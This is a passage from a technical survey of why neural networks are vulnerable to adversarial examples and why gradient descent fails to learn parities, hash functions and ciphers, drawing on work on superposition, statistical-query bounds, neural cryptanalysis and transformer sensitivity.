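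Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how many dimensions the CIFAR-10 photographs in a class vary in. Counting the directions with substantial variation gives about 10 of a possible 3,072, and another measure gives about 20. By the first measure, the region of inputs that a standard network assigns to the class with over 90% confidence has about 3,060 dimensions. A region that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every image, which would explain why a small change can make the network classify any photograph as a cat.

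Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust, but even the most robust had regions far larger than the one the photographs occupy. The sampling method may exaggerate the link between dimension and robustness. Salvatore and colleagues sampled each region by starting from random noise and following the input gradient until the network was confident. If a network is easy to fool, the noise barely has to change, so the samples keep nearly all of the noise's dimensions.

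### Features that share neurons

The way networks store information may also make them fragile. Many researchers treat a concept inside a network, such as "wheel", as a direction in the space of its neurons' activations. Twenty neurons have room for only 20 directions at right angles, but they can represent 100 concepts if the directions overlap slightly. This arrangement, called superposition, works because most concepts are absent from any given input, so the overlaps seldom add up, but an attacker can change the input so that they do. If 50 other concepts each pass on a tenth of their activation to "wheel", raising each of them by 0.1 raises "wheel" by 0.5, although the image contains no more evidence of a wheel.

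Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer led the networks to pack in more of them, which is called superposition, and this generally made the networks easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In the much larger ResNet18, an indirect measure suggested that more robust versions have less superposition, but Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly to test whether robustness would change as a result.

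In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues used a small linear network to pick the class with the most evidence in the input. None of 1,000 attacks succeeded when the network's middle layer had one dimension per class. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between classes.

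Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers, a more modern kind of image classifier, on CIFAR-10. When they limited the last layer before the output to two dimensions, the overlaps predicted how an attack would disturb the classes it was not aimed at, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, one per class, attacks still succeeded but the correlation fell to 0.16. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but is not necessary for them. In their view, linearity lets an attacker use the gradient, and the overlaps determine which directions are sensitive.

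### Changes that fool people too

All these explanations assume that a small change leaves the right answer the same. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this on people. They altered photographs by a Euclidean distance of at most 30, less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet pictures. Online participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animal categories.

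Changes designed to fool an ordinary network had little effect on people, but those designed to fool an adversarially trained network led people to abandon the original category about 90% of the time. When the changes targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real picture of the animal, with the same limit on the size of the change, had no such effect. People still needed changes about twice as large as the adversarially trained networks did to make errors at the same rate.

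A change within a budget of 30 can make a photograph of a dog look like a frog to people. "Frog" is then the correct label, so a classifier shouldn't be expected to keep its original label at that budget. Human vision suggests that stable classification is possible at small budgets, but this evidence is weak because nobody can compute the input gradient of a brain. A search guided by that gradient might find much smaller changes that fool people.

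Davis is cautiously optimistic in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, partly because of this result, and the other experiments give some support to that view. An ordinary network became partly robust when trained on cleaner data, and the spheres network learned a perfect boundary when given more data. No theorem rules out a stable classifier for photographs either, but such a classifier would have to ignore the non-robust features and would therefore lose some accuracy on normal images.

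### Which causes a hash-like model would address

If a model were hash-like, an attacker could not predict how small input changes would affect its output. This matters most for errors that an attacker can find only with the model's own gradient. Nakkiran's bugs are such errors, because they are specific to one network and studying another does not reveal them. So are the errors on the spheres, which did not turn up in 20 million random samples. Overlaps between features would also be harder to exploit if an attacker could not work out which small changes add up.

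Non-robust features would remain a problem for a hash-like model. An attacker can learn them by training an ordinary network on similar photographs, without seeing the hash-like model. If that model classifies using the same features, it has to respond to them consistently, and the attacker can exploit that without a gradient. The only remedy is for the model to stop using them. The concentration theorems would also still apply wherever their conditions hold, because they establish that errors are nearby, however hard those errors are to find. Where a small change alters what people see, there is no error for a hash-like model to make harder to find.

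## Why does gradient descent fail on hash-like functions?

In a search for an input whose SHA-256 output starts with 16 zero bits, a near miss is no evidence that a solution is close. Gradient descent has the same problem when learning a hash-like function from examples. Weights that are almost right can perform no better than random ones, so the parameter gradient contains almost no information about which function to learn. Neural networks can compute hash functions exactly, so the difficulty is in finding the right weights.

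### Networks can compute hash functions

In *Exploring the Cryptographic Limits of Transformer Networks*, Domunco, Draguns and colleagues (2026) used a compiler instead of training to build small versions of three hash designs into networks. One was Keccak, the design behind the SHA-3 standard. Like SHA-256, it scrambles its input by repeating a short sequence of operations called a round. The compiler replaces each logical operation on bits with neurons that switch on when enough of their inputs are on.

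For one block of input, the compiled Keccak network has six layers per round plus two, and its widest layer has 11 neurons for each bit of the internal state. SHA-3 uses 24 rounds and a 1,600-bit state, so by these formulas it would need 146 layers of up to 17,600 neurons. Domunco and colleagues checked the formulas only on toy versions and leave open whether gradient descent could find such weights from examples.

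The 11 comes from an operation that replaces each bit with the parity of 11 bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Gradient descent fails even on parity, which is far simpler than a hash.

### Parities

A parity function depends only on a fixed subset of its input bits. It outputs +1 if an even number of them are 1, and −1 if an odd number are. An input of d bits has 2^d subsets, so there are 2^d parities. Like a hash, a parity has high sensitivity, because flipping any one bit in its subset changes the output.

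One hidden layer of ReLU neurons can compute any parity. The network adds up the bits in the subset and passes the total through a zigzag function, which alternates between +1 and −1 at successive whole numbers. Each neuron produces one bend in the zigzag, so the number of neurons needed grows in proportion to d.

Training has to find which bits belong to the subset, but a partly correct subset predicts no better than random guessing. Suppose the correct subset has 15 bits and the network has found 14 of them. Its answer is right when the missing bit is 0 and wrong when it is 1, so on random inputs it is right half the time.

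### How much the gradient depends on the target

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turned this problem into a theorem. Someone picks a target function h at random from a family H and uses it to label the training examples. Let F_h(w) be the average loss of a network with weights w on examples labelled by h. The theorem concerns how much the parameter gradient at w varies from one target to another:

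```
Var = average over h of  || ∇F_h(w) − ∇F_avg(w) ||²

∇F_avg(w) = the gradient at w averaged over all targets in H
```

If this variance is tiny, the gradient at w is nearly the same for almost every target function, so training takes nearly the same steps regardless of which function generated the labels.

The theorem requires the targets to be orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different targets averages to zero over the inputs. For targets whose values are +1 or −1,

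```
Var ≤ G(w)² / |H|
```

Here |H| is the number of functions in the family, and G(w)² is an upper bound on the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. The result holds for any network architecture, with the squared-error loss and common classification losses.

The proof for the squared-error loss starts from the parameter gradient, which is the average, over all inputs, of the network's error times the gradient of its output. The error is the output minus h(x), so only the part containing h(x) depends on the target. That part measures how strongly h correlates with each component of the output's gradient. Orthogonal functions behave like perpendicular directions in space, and by Pythagoras' theorem the squared components of a vector along perpendicular directions add up to at most its squared length. The squared correlations for all |H|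 targets therefore add up to at most G², so their average is at most G²/|H|.

Parities satisfy the requirement when the inputs are uniformly random. Multiplying two parities cancels every bit that is in both subsets, because (−1) × (−1) = 1, and leaves the parity of the bits in exactly one subset. For example, the parity of bits 1 and 2 times the parity of bits 2 and 3 is the parity of bits 1 and 3. If the two subsets differ, at least one bit remains. That bit is 0 as often as 1, so the product averages to zero.

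With d = 30 there are about 1.07 billion parities, so the variance is at most about a billionth of G². The part of the gradient that depends on the target therefore typically has a length of at most G/32,768, the square root of that bound. A training program estimates the gradient from a batch of m random examples, with an error of roughly G/√m. The batch would need about a billion examples for the target-dependent part to be as large as the error, and that is roughly the number of possible inputs.

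Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also tried to train networks on random parities. Each network had one hidden layer of 10d ReLU neurons, which is more than enough to compute any parity. They used the hinge loss, which is zero once the output has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. As d increased, accuracy after a given number of steps fell. At around d = 30, accuracy did not rise above chance in a reasonable time.

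In *Provable limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2018) report the same failure with images. Each image was a 13 by 13 grid of squares, coloured black or white at random, and the label was the parity of the number of black squares. A network with three hidden layers memorised the labels of its 1,000 training images but did no better than guessing on new ones.

The theorem assumes that the target is a random member of a large family. A designer who knows in advance which subset of bits determines the parity can choose a network that suits it, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the bits. Abbe and Sandon point out that random starting weights remove this advantage because they treat all input bits alike. If training fails on random subsets of a given size, it therefore also fails on any particular subset of that size.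 SHA-256 is a single published function without this symmetry, so the evidence that gradient descent cannot learn it comes from experiments.

### Statistical queries

A wider class of algorithms has the same weakness. In the statistical query model, a learning algorithm can query only averages over the whole distribution, not individual examples. It can query, for instance, how often the label is +1 when bits 3 and 7 are equal, and each answer may be off by a small tolerance. Every component of a parameter gradient is an average of this kind, so gradient descent with approximate gradients is a statistical query algorithm. Such algorithms cannot learn parities efficiently.

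This also follows from Pythagoras' theorem. Suppose each query returns the average of some quantity between −1 and 1, to within a tolerance of 0.001. The quantity can have a correlation above 0.001 with at most a million different parities. The same answer is within tolerance for all the other parities, so one query rules out at most a million candidates. With 100 input bits there are about 10^30 candidates, so ruling them out takes on the order of 10^24 queries.

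An algorithm that uses individual examples can do far better. Each example gives one linear equation modulo 2 about which bits are in the subset. Slightly more than d random examples are usually enough to solve for the subset. For a parity over an unknown subset of the 169 squares in Abbe and Sandon's images, 200 examples would almost certainly be enough.

An attacker can also easily change a parity's output. If the subset is random, flipping input bits one at a time takes about two attempts on average. A function can therefore be very hard to learn by gradient descent and still offer no protection against attack.

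How long the failure lasts depends on the error in the gradients. Takhanov (2025), in *The informativeness of the gradient revisited*, adapts a theorem by Shamir that supposes each gradient may be wrong by up to δ and the variance is at most δ³ at every setting of the weights. The errors can then make the result of the first p/δ training steps independent of the target, with probability at least 1 − p.

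For parities of 100 bits with G = 1, the theorem allows an error of about 10^-10, and a billion steps would then achieve nothing with 90% probability. For 30 bits, the allowed error is about 0.001 and the guarantee covers only about a hundred steps, so the experiment at d = 30 is evidence of a worse failure than the theorem proves. The theorem also assumes that errors hide the target as effectively as possible, which ordinary rounding and sampling errors may not do.

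### Universal hashing and learning with errors

Few families of functions are exactly orthogonal, so Takhanov replaces this requirement with approximate pairwise independence. A family is pairwise independent if, for any two different inputs x and x′ and a random function h from the family, h(x) and h(x′) are independent random values, so knowing one gives no information about the other. Universal hashing, where a program picks its hash function at random, uses such families. One example is ax + b, with a and b chosen at random and all arithmetic in a finite field.

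For losses whose slope is limited, Takhanov's bound on the variance of each component of the gradient is, up to a constant factor,

```
(average squared derivative of the output for that weight)
    × ( ε + √(probability that two random inputs are identical) )
```

The first term in the second bracket, ε, measures how far the family is from pairwise independence. The gradient is an average of contributions from many inputs. If the target's outputs at different inputs are independent, these contributions vary independently from target to target and mostly cancel in the average. Any dependence between the outputs weakens the cancellation.

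The second term appears because cancellation also needs a large variety of inputs. If the same few inputs keep recurring, their contributions do not average out. The bound shrinks as the collision entropy of the inputs grows. Collision entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that two random inputs are identical, so "collision" here means drawing the same input twice, not a hash collision.

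For parities, this bound is weaker than the earlier one. With d = 30, it gives about 1/32,768, while the earlier theorem gives a billionth. But this bound covers many more families and losses, including one that matters in cryptography.

Learning with errors is the problem of finding a secret list of n whole numbers from many random lists. Each random list comes with its dot product with the secret, modulo a number q, with a small error added. Recent encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers rely on this problem being hard.

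Takhanov treats it as a learning task in which a network has to predict the dot product for new lists. In real encryption schemes, n is typically about 544 and q about 1,000. With these values, if the random lists are uniform, the decisive factor in the bound is about 10^-800. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so it could not register a signal this small, and straightforward training on such examples has no realistic chance of working.

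### Ways to restore the signal

Parities of small subsets of the input bits are one exception. If the parity is known to involve only k of the n input bits, the number of candidates falls from 2^n to the number of ways to choose k bits. For 3 bits out of 30, this is 4,060, and the part of the gradient that depends on the target can be as large as G/64. Abbe and Sandon describe a network that can learn such sparse parities because its first layer contains every product of k bits, but for 15 bits out of 30 that layer would contain about 155 million products. They proved that gradient descent with slightly noisy gradients can learn random parities of k bits in a reasonable time only if k stays fixed as n grows.

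Extra labels can also help. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network on sets of small images, each showing a line that sloped up or down, to predict the parity of the slopes. With parity as the only label, training slowed as the number of images per set grew, until the network made no visible progress in 20,000 steps. When they also provided each line's slope as a label, so that the network got credit for partial answers, it did much better within 2,500 steps.

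Inputs with low collision entropy increase the second term of Takhanov's bound, so the gradient may contain useful information, though the bound doesn't guarantee it. Machine-learning attacks on learning with errors exploit this. Takhanov reproduces results from one such attack, SALSA, for secrets with 50 entries, mostly 0s and the rest 1s. When the numbers in the random lists covered only 40% of the possible range, SALSA fully recovered every secret.

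At 65% of the range, it recovered between 74% and 88% of the entries. That is a weak result, because guessing 0 for every entry would get at least 70% to 84% right, depending on the secret.

A real attacker receives lists whose numbers cover the whole range. With 50 entries, only about one list in 10^20 has all its numbers in the lowest 40%, so waiting for suitable lists is hopeless. Attackers instead combine the lists they have into new ones with smaller numbers, which takes a lot of computation. Takhanov cites a recent attack of this kind at sizes approaching those in the standards, but the secrets it targeted had a restricted form that makes them easier to find.

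*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) gives the most general exception. It proves that stochastic gradient descent, if it starts from a specially built network, can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities. The starting weights, which do not depend on the target, turn the network into a kind of computer, so that the training steps carry out another learning algorithm, such as solving linear equations.

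This works when each step uses a single example, because the gradient then depends on that example's label and the network can store it. Averaging over a large batch destroys this information. Abbe and Sandon's lower bound on the error of noisy gradient descent depends on 1/m, where m is the batch size, plus a measure of how well one random target predicts another. For parities this measure is 2^-n, so the bound approaches the error of random guessing when m is very large, but rules out nothing when m is 1.

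Nobody trains networks this way in practice, since running the other algorithm directly would be simpler. But the result shows that any theorem that rules out learning parities by stochastic gradient descent must restrict the starting weights, the noise or the batch size. For a secure cipher, no choice of starting weights can help, because an efficient algorithm that learned to predict the cipher's output from examples would break it.

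Gradient descent avoids these problems on photographs because their labels are correlated with one another and with simple features. In Abbe and Sandon's example, the objects in a picture are related to whether it was taken outdoors, which is related to whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A random network's output is likely to be slightly correlated with that pixel's colour. Some small changes to the network's weights strengthen the correlation, so gradient descent can start by making those changes.

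### Training on real ciphers and hash functions

Most experiments in this area use ciphers. Like hashes, ciphers scramble their input over many rounds, and researchers can weaken them by leaving rounds out. The researchers fix a secret key, encrypt many random messages, and train a network to predict the encrypted version of new messages. A network that has learned nothing gets about 50% of the bits right.

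Xiao, Hao and Yao (2019), in *Neural Cryptanalysis*, tested this on DES, an old encryption standard with 16 rounds. A network with one wide hidden layer predicted 99.7% of the bits after one round. The baseline is 75%, because one round changes only half of the bits. The network also beat chance after two rounds, but after three its accuracy stayed at 50%, even with about a million training examples. Xiao and colleagues could not reproduce earlier claims that networks had learned the full cipher.

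In *Scalable Neural Cryptanalysis of Block Ciphers in Federated Attack Environments*, Jeong, Park and Moon (2026) trained recurrent networks on about a million examples per cipher. The ciphers included DES, AES-128 (the current standard), and SPECK32/64 (a lightweight cipher that encrypts 32 bits at a time).

| Cipher | Rounds in the full cipher | Most rounds learned above chance | Rounds at which accuracy was about 50% | Experiment |
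|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 16 | 2 | 3 | Xiao and colleagues |
| DES | 16 | 1 | 2 | Jeong and colleagues |
| SPECK32/64 | 22 | 1 | 2 | Jeong and colleagues |
| AES-128 | 10 | 0 | 1 | Jeong and colleagues |

These limits come partly from the networks and the training. Each round of DES computes new values for half of the block and only moves the other half. After two rounds, half of the output bits are therefore exactly those that the first round computed, and they are no harder to learn than before. The network of Jeong and colleagues predicted these bits almost perfectly when it trained on one round. Doing the same on two rounds would have given it about 75% accuracy, even with random guesses for the other bits, but it scored 49.98%, no better than chance.

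Jeong and colleagues also report perfect accuracy on the full versions of two teaching ciphers, simplified DES and simplified AES. These encrypt only 16 bits at a time, so there are 65,536 possible messages. A million random examples would include nearly all of them, so the networks could succeed by memorising a table.

There is less evidence on hash functions themselves. *Using fuzzy bits and neural networks to partially invert few rounds* (2019) describes using neural networks to recover the message from the output of a shortened hash function. For MD5, an older hash function with 64 steps, the networks got 17% of the message bits wrong after one step, 27% after two and 41% after four, compared with about 50% for random guesses. After one of SHA-256's 64 rounds, they got about 6 bits wrong on average, compared with 32 for random guesses.

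Networks do better on an easier task. In 2019 the cryptographer Aron Gohr trained networks to examine pairs of encrypted messages and decide whether the original messages differed in one particular way or at random. Such a network, called a neural distinguisher, needs only a slight statistical bias in the pairs and does not have to predict any output bit. Gohr's repository, *deep speck*, contains trained distinguishers for the cipher SPECK32/64 with five to eight rounds.

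*SoK*, a survey of this research by Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, reports that the eight-round version required training in stages, with a network first learning fewer rounds and then training on more. The signal can also shrink abruptly as rounds are added. On the 12-round scrambling function inside the hash Ascon-Hash, one experiment reached 98.6% accuracy at three rounds, and another, with a somewhat different set-up, reached 50.7% at four. The second experiment was tested on 20 million encrypted outputs, so its small advantage over chance is probably real.

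Gerault and colleagues also warn that some published successes are doubtful. One paper claimed to distinguish seven rounds of the GIFT cipher because its network reached 65% accuracy on the training data, but the network scored 50.02% on new data. Another claimed 96% accuracy on a full version of GIFT without giving the evidence such a result would need.

Progress since 2019 has been slow. In *Rethinking Learning-based Symmetric Cryptanalysis*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) extended the distinguisher for SPECK32/64 from eight rounds to nine, which they call a record. They transformed the data before training to simplify the network's task.

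HKHLR's *Exploring Future Directions of Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis*, a report from a supercomputing network in the German state of Hesse, describes another attempt in 2025. Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt first trained networks on selected eight- and nine-round examples in which the pattern was easier to detect, then gradually added the rest. The networks did well at first, but at nine rounds their advantage disappeared once they had to train on unselected data.

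## How does sensitivity to inputs affect training?

Each round of a cipher or hash spreads a small input change further, and after a few rounds gradient descent can no longer learn the resulting function. A deep network also applies a similar operation repeatedly. If every layer enlarges small differences between inputs, the whole network becomes very sensitive to its input, and the same enlargement makes its parameter gradients unmanageably large. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can compute highly sensitive functions of long inputs, but only with weights set so precisely that almost any small change to them stops the network from computing the function.

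### Order and chaos in random networks

*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) studies what deep networks do to their inputs before training, when the weights are still random. Each neuron adds a constant, called a bias, to a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the total through a function such as tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. The weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of neurons in the previous layer, and the biases come from one with variance σ_b².

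In a very wide network, the randomness averages out, and simple formulas predict what happens from layer to layer. The mean square of the neurons' totals settles at a fixed value, q*, often within four layers. The correlation between a layer's responses to two inputs (1 if identical, 0 if unrelated) takes longer to settle, typically about 20 layers.

Whether two nearly identical inputs become more or less alike depends on a number called χ₁ (chi-one):

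```
χ₁ = σ_w² × average of [ φ'(√q* z) ]²
```

Here φ' is the slope of the neuron's activation function, and z is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. On average, a layer multiplies the squared length of a small random change to its input by χ₁. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so χ₁ can exceed 1 for tanh neurons only if σ_w² also exceeds 1.

When χ₁ is below 1, small differences shrink, and after enough layers every input gives nearly the same output. Poole and colleagues call this the ordered phase. In the chaotic phase, where χ₁ is above 1, nearby inputs separate until their correlation reaches a fixed value below 1. This value is the same for every pair of inputs, and it is close to 0 when the weights are large enough.

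The chaotic phase is the hash-like one, because the outputs of a deep chaotic network no longer show whether two inputs were close together. Adding layers strengthens this effect, as adding rounds does in a hash. When Poole and colleagues passed a circle of inputs through chaotic networks, the circle became a tangle whose total curvature grew exponentially with the number of layers but not with their width.

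Suppose χ₁ is 1.5 and two inputs differ by a thousandth of their length, so that their squared difference is a millionth of their squared length. Each layer multiplies the squared difference by 1.5, and 1.5^34 is about 970,000. After about 34 layers, the difference is therefore roughly as large as the signals themselves. (The growth slows towards the end, because χ₁ describes only small differences.)

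### Exploding and vanishing gradients

Backpropagation passes through the same layers in reverse. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) showed in *Deep Information Propagation* that if all layers have the same width, each step back multiplies the average squared gradient by the same χ₁. Over the 34 layers in the example, the squared gradient grows about a millionfold, and the gradient about a thousandfold. This is the exploding gradient problem, in which a training step small enough for the first layers barely changes the last ones. If χ₁ is 2/3 instead, the squared gradient shrinks about a millionfold and the first layers hardly learn, which is the vanishing gradient problem.

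The derivation assumes that the weights in the backward pass are independent of those in the forward pass, which is not true. Even so, when Schoenholz and colleagues measured the gradients of random networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons on MNIST, the squared gradients grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer, at close to the predicted rates.

They then trained networks with between 10 and 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, starting from weight variances between 1 and 4. They calculated a depth scale for each setting to predict which networks would train. The depth scale is the number of layers over which the gap between the correlation of two inputs and its final value shrinks by a factor of about 2.7. Training worked in networks of up to about six times this depth and failed in deeper ones. The pattern was similar for both data sets and for two training methods.

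In the ordered phase, the depth scale is −1/ln(χ₁). By this rule, a network with χ₁ = 0.9 can have up to about 57 layers, and one with χ₁ = 0.99 up to about 600. The limit grows without bound as χ₁ approaches 1 from either side, so very deep networks of this type have to start near the border between order and chaos.

An experiment with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, showed that the size of the gradient is only part of the explanation. Near the border, dropout leaves the size of the gradient stable but makes the network respond differently even to two copies of the same input. Switching off 1% of the neurons limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers. Training apparently also needs similar inputs to have similar gradients, so that a step that reduces the loss on one example helps with others. Deep in the chaotic phase this similarity is lost, much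 as the contributions of different inputs cancel when a network is trained to compute a parity.

The theory describes wide, fully connected networks at the start of training. It does not apply directly to ReLU neurons, whose outputs have no upper limit. It also shows only that a deep network is hard to train if it starts in the chaotic phase, not whether training could begin near the border and end in that phase.

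### Residual connections and normalisation

Many modern networks have residual connections, which add a copy of a layer's input to its output. Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, give a formula for how the similarity between two inputs changes in such a network. It implies that each layer multiplies a small squared difference by

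```
γ² + σ_w² × average of [ φ'(√q z) ]²
```

where γ is the factor that multiplies the copy and q is the current mean square of the neurons' totals. If γ is 1, σ_w² is 0.1 and the neurons use tanh, the factor is between 1 and 1.1. Over 34 layers, the squared difference then grows at most about 26-fold. Without the residual connections, the same weights would shrink it at least tenfold in every layer. Residual connections therefore make a much wider range of starting weights usable. They do this by slowing the growth of differences, so they do not make a strongly chaotic network any easier to train.

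Normalisation rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread. Schoenholz and colleagues list one version, batch normalisation, among the methods that help signals pass through many layers. But normalisation can also increase sensitivity. When values are almost equal, dividing by their small spread magnifies the differences between them, and a transformer can use this to compute parity.

### The sensitivity of Boolean functions

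A Boolean function takes n bits and returns one of two answers. Its sensitivity at a particular input is the number of bits that would change the answer if someone flipped them one at a time. The average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all 2^n inputs. Three functions of 101 bits show how much it can vary:

| Function | What it computes | Minimum sensitivity | Average sensitivity | Maximum sensitivity |
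|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Whether the number of 1s is even | 101 | 101 | 101 |
| Majority | Whether most bits are 1 | 0 | about 8 | 51 |
| FIRST | The value of the first bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With 101 input bits, a single flip can change the majority only when there are 50 or 51 ones, which is true of about 16% of inputs. For each of those inputs, flipping any one of 51 bits changes the majority. The average sensitivity of majority grows in proportion to √n, while parity's is always n. Because of the avalanche effect, a single output bit of SHA-256 has an average sensitivity of about n/2, the same as a typical random function.

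Transformers are strongly biased towards functions with low average sensitivity. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) estimated the sensitivity of functions computed by networks with random weights, mostly on 20-bit inputs. When the weights were drawn uniformly from a wide range, most transformers had sensitivities close to zero. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one item at a time, were sensitive much more often. With the starting weights used in practice, both types had low sensitivity, though transformers' was lower.

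Transformers remained less sensitive than LSTMs after training. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained both on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels until they made no errors. Both became more sensitive as they fitted the labels, but the transformers ended up much less sensitive than the LSTMs.

### Steep minima in transformers

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this tendency by the shape of the loss landscape. In a transformer, each position receives information from the others through attention, which computes a weighted average. Changing one bit typically shifts an average over n positions by about 1/n. To compute parity, the network has to flip its answer in response to this small shift.

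It can do this with large weights or with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the values at a position and divides by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.001, the division magnifies differences a thousandfold. Hahn and Rofin proved that

```
C × average of (magnification)²  ≥  (average sensitivity) / √(n log n)  −  H/n
```

C depends on the size of the weights, H is the number of attention averages computed in parallel in each layer, and the magnification is multiplied across all layers. The right-hand side grows roughly as √n for parity, so a transformer with weights of a fixed size needs more magnification as inputs get longer. It does not grow for majority, so the theorem requires no extra magnification on average.

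High magnification requires the values at some position to be almost exactly equal, and a small random change to the weights will very probably push them apart. The magnification then drops sharply, and the sensitivity drops with it. A function much less sensitive than parity must disagree with parity on many inputs, so the loss rises steeply in almost every direction around the solution.

Hahn and Rofin define sharpness as the average squared change in a transformer's output after a small random change to its weights. They prove that if a wide transformer computes parity as 1 or −1, its sharpness approaches at least about 1 as inputs get longer, however small the change to the weights. A network that outputs 0 for every input also has an average squared error of 1, so the changed transformer can be as bad as one that has learned nothing. The theorem requires the width to be more than 12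 times the number of layers, which is usual in practice.

They tested this on two-layer transformers trained on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, and measured sharpness by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight. For parity, sharpness rose by about 0.05 with each extra bit and was already close to 1 at 30 bits. For majority it rose by 0.0018 per bit, and for FIRST by less than 0.0001. During training on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero, apparently because gradient descent had reached a narrow minimum.

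Training a model to produce intermediate steps removes the problem. Hahn and Rofin also trained a transformer to write the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each step depends on only two bits, the previous result and the next input bit. Sharpness stayed low even for inputs of around 300 bits, although flipping any input bit still changes the final answer. This works because the training data include the correct intermediate results, which help in the same way as the extra labels that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave their network. Someone who knows how a hash works could supply its intermediate values too, but training examples with only inputs and final outputs don't include them.

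The theorem describes the solutions, not the path training takes, so it does not prove that gradient descent must fail. But stochastic gradient descent tends to settle in flat minima, so it is less likely to find or stay in such a steep one.

### How much of the weight space sensitive functions occupy

In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) analyzed minimum sensitivity, the lowest sensitivity a function has at any input. They proved that, with probability 1, a transformer with random weights has some inputs of sensitivity zero at every sufficiently large length. Parity and FIRST have no such inputs, so the weight settings that compute them correctly at all lengths form a set of measure zero. Such a set is like a line drawn on a sheet of paper, which has no area, so a randomly chosen point on the paper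 almost never lands on it.

This is a property of transformers, not of Boolean functions in general. A randomly chosen Boolean function has only about a 63% chance of having an input with sensitivity zero.

The paper calls functions without such inputs "provably unlearnable", but that goes further than the proof. The theorem is about randomly chosen weights, while gradient descent adjusts the weights to fit the data. FIRST is a counterexample from the paper's own experiments. All the transformers that Kövér and colleagues trained to compute it on 100-bit strings learned it perfectly, while those trained on parity failed. The theorem also rules out the parity of 4 bits out of 40 once the input is long enough, yet transformers learned this function in the experiments of Bhattamishra and colleagues.

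Kövér and colleagues acknowledge that their result may apply only to inputs longer than people use in practice. For a transformer with width D and L layers, their formula guarantees at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) inputs of sensitivity zero at length N. If D is 128 and L is 2, this is N^26.75, which is more than the total number of N-bit inputs until N reaches about 206, so the guarantee cannot hold for such a network at 100 bits. At that length, average sensitivity is the better guide, since the transformers learned FIRST and majority but not parity.

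The theorem also assumes that layer normalisation divides by the exact standard deviation. Real programs add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which limits the magnification. Kövér and colleagues proved that, with this constant, a transformer with weights of bounded size can compute a function on arbitrarily long inputs with a fixed margin of confidence only if the function gives the same answer to every input of a given length. That rules out even majority, which transformers learn easily at 100 bits, so theorems about unlimited length are a poor guide to what training can achieve in practice.

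### Curvature and the degree of a function

Every function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities of subsets of those bits. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) worked out by hand the weights of a small transformer that computes a sum of s parities of k bits each. They proved that the total curvature of the loss at this solution is at most proportional to s × k³, so going from 2-bit to 4-bit parities raises the upper bound eightfold.

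Because this is an upper bound, it shows only that low-degree functions have fairly flat solutions. The evidence that high-degree functions lack them comes from Hahn and Rofin's theorem and from training. Lintilhac and Shaikh trained transformers on 8,192 examples of random functions with degrees from 1 to 5. The trained solutions were roughly a hundredth as curved as the hand-built ones, and their curvature generally increased with degree. The gap between training and test error also increased with degree, and did so faster than proportionally.

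Degree 5 was the highest degree at which training succeeded, and training took many times longer there than at lower degrees. Curvature also rose less at degree 5 than expected from the hand-built solution, so training may have produced a different kind of solution in those networks.

Lintilhac and Shaikh also derived upper limits on the error for parity. The limit grows linearly with input length when the model uses intermediate steps and exponentially when it doesn't. Both limits assume that training finds a solution at least as flat as the hand-built one, with weights at least as small. The true error could be far below either limit, so the comparison supports Hahn and Rofin's explanation but doesn't prove it.

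### Average and worst-case sensitivity

A bias towards low average sensitivity does not make a model stable. Suppose a classifier with 10,001 input bits always returns the value of one bit that has nothing to do with the right answer. Flipping a random bit changes the classifier's answer once in 10,001 tries on average, but an attacker who knows which bit matters can change the answer on every input by flipping that bit.

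This classifier has an average sensitivity of 1, the lowest possible for a function that gives both answers equally often. By this measure it is one of the simplest possible functions, even though an attacker can always change its answer with a single flip. For outputs of 1 and −1, the average sensitivity equals the average size of the parities that make up the function, weighted by their squared coefficients, which add up to 1. A function that gives both answers equally often has no constant part, which is the parity of size zero, so all its parities have a size of at least 1 and their weighted average does too.

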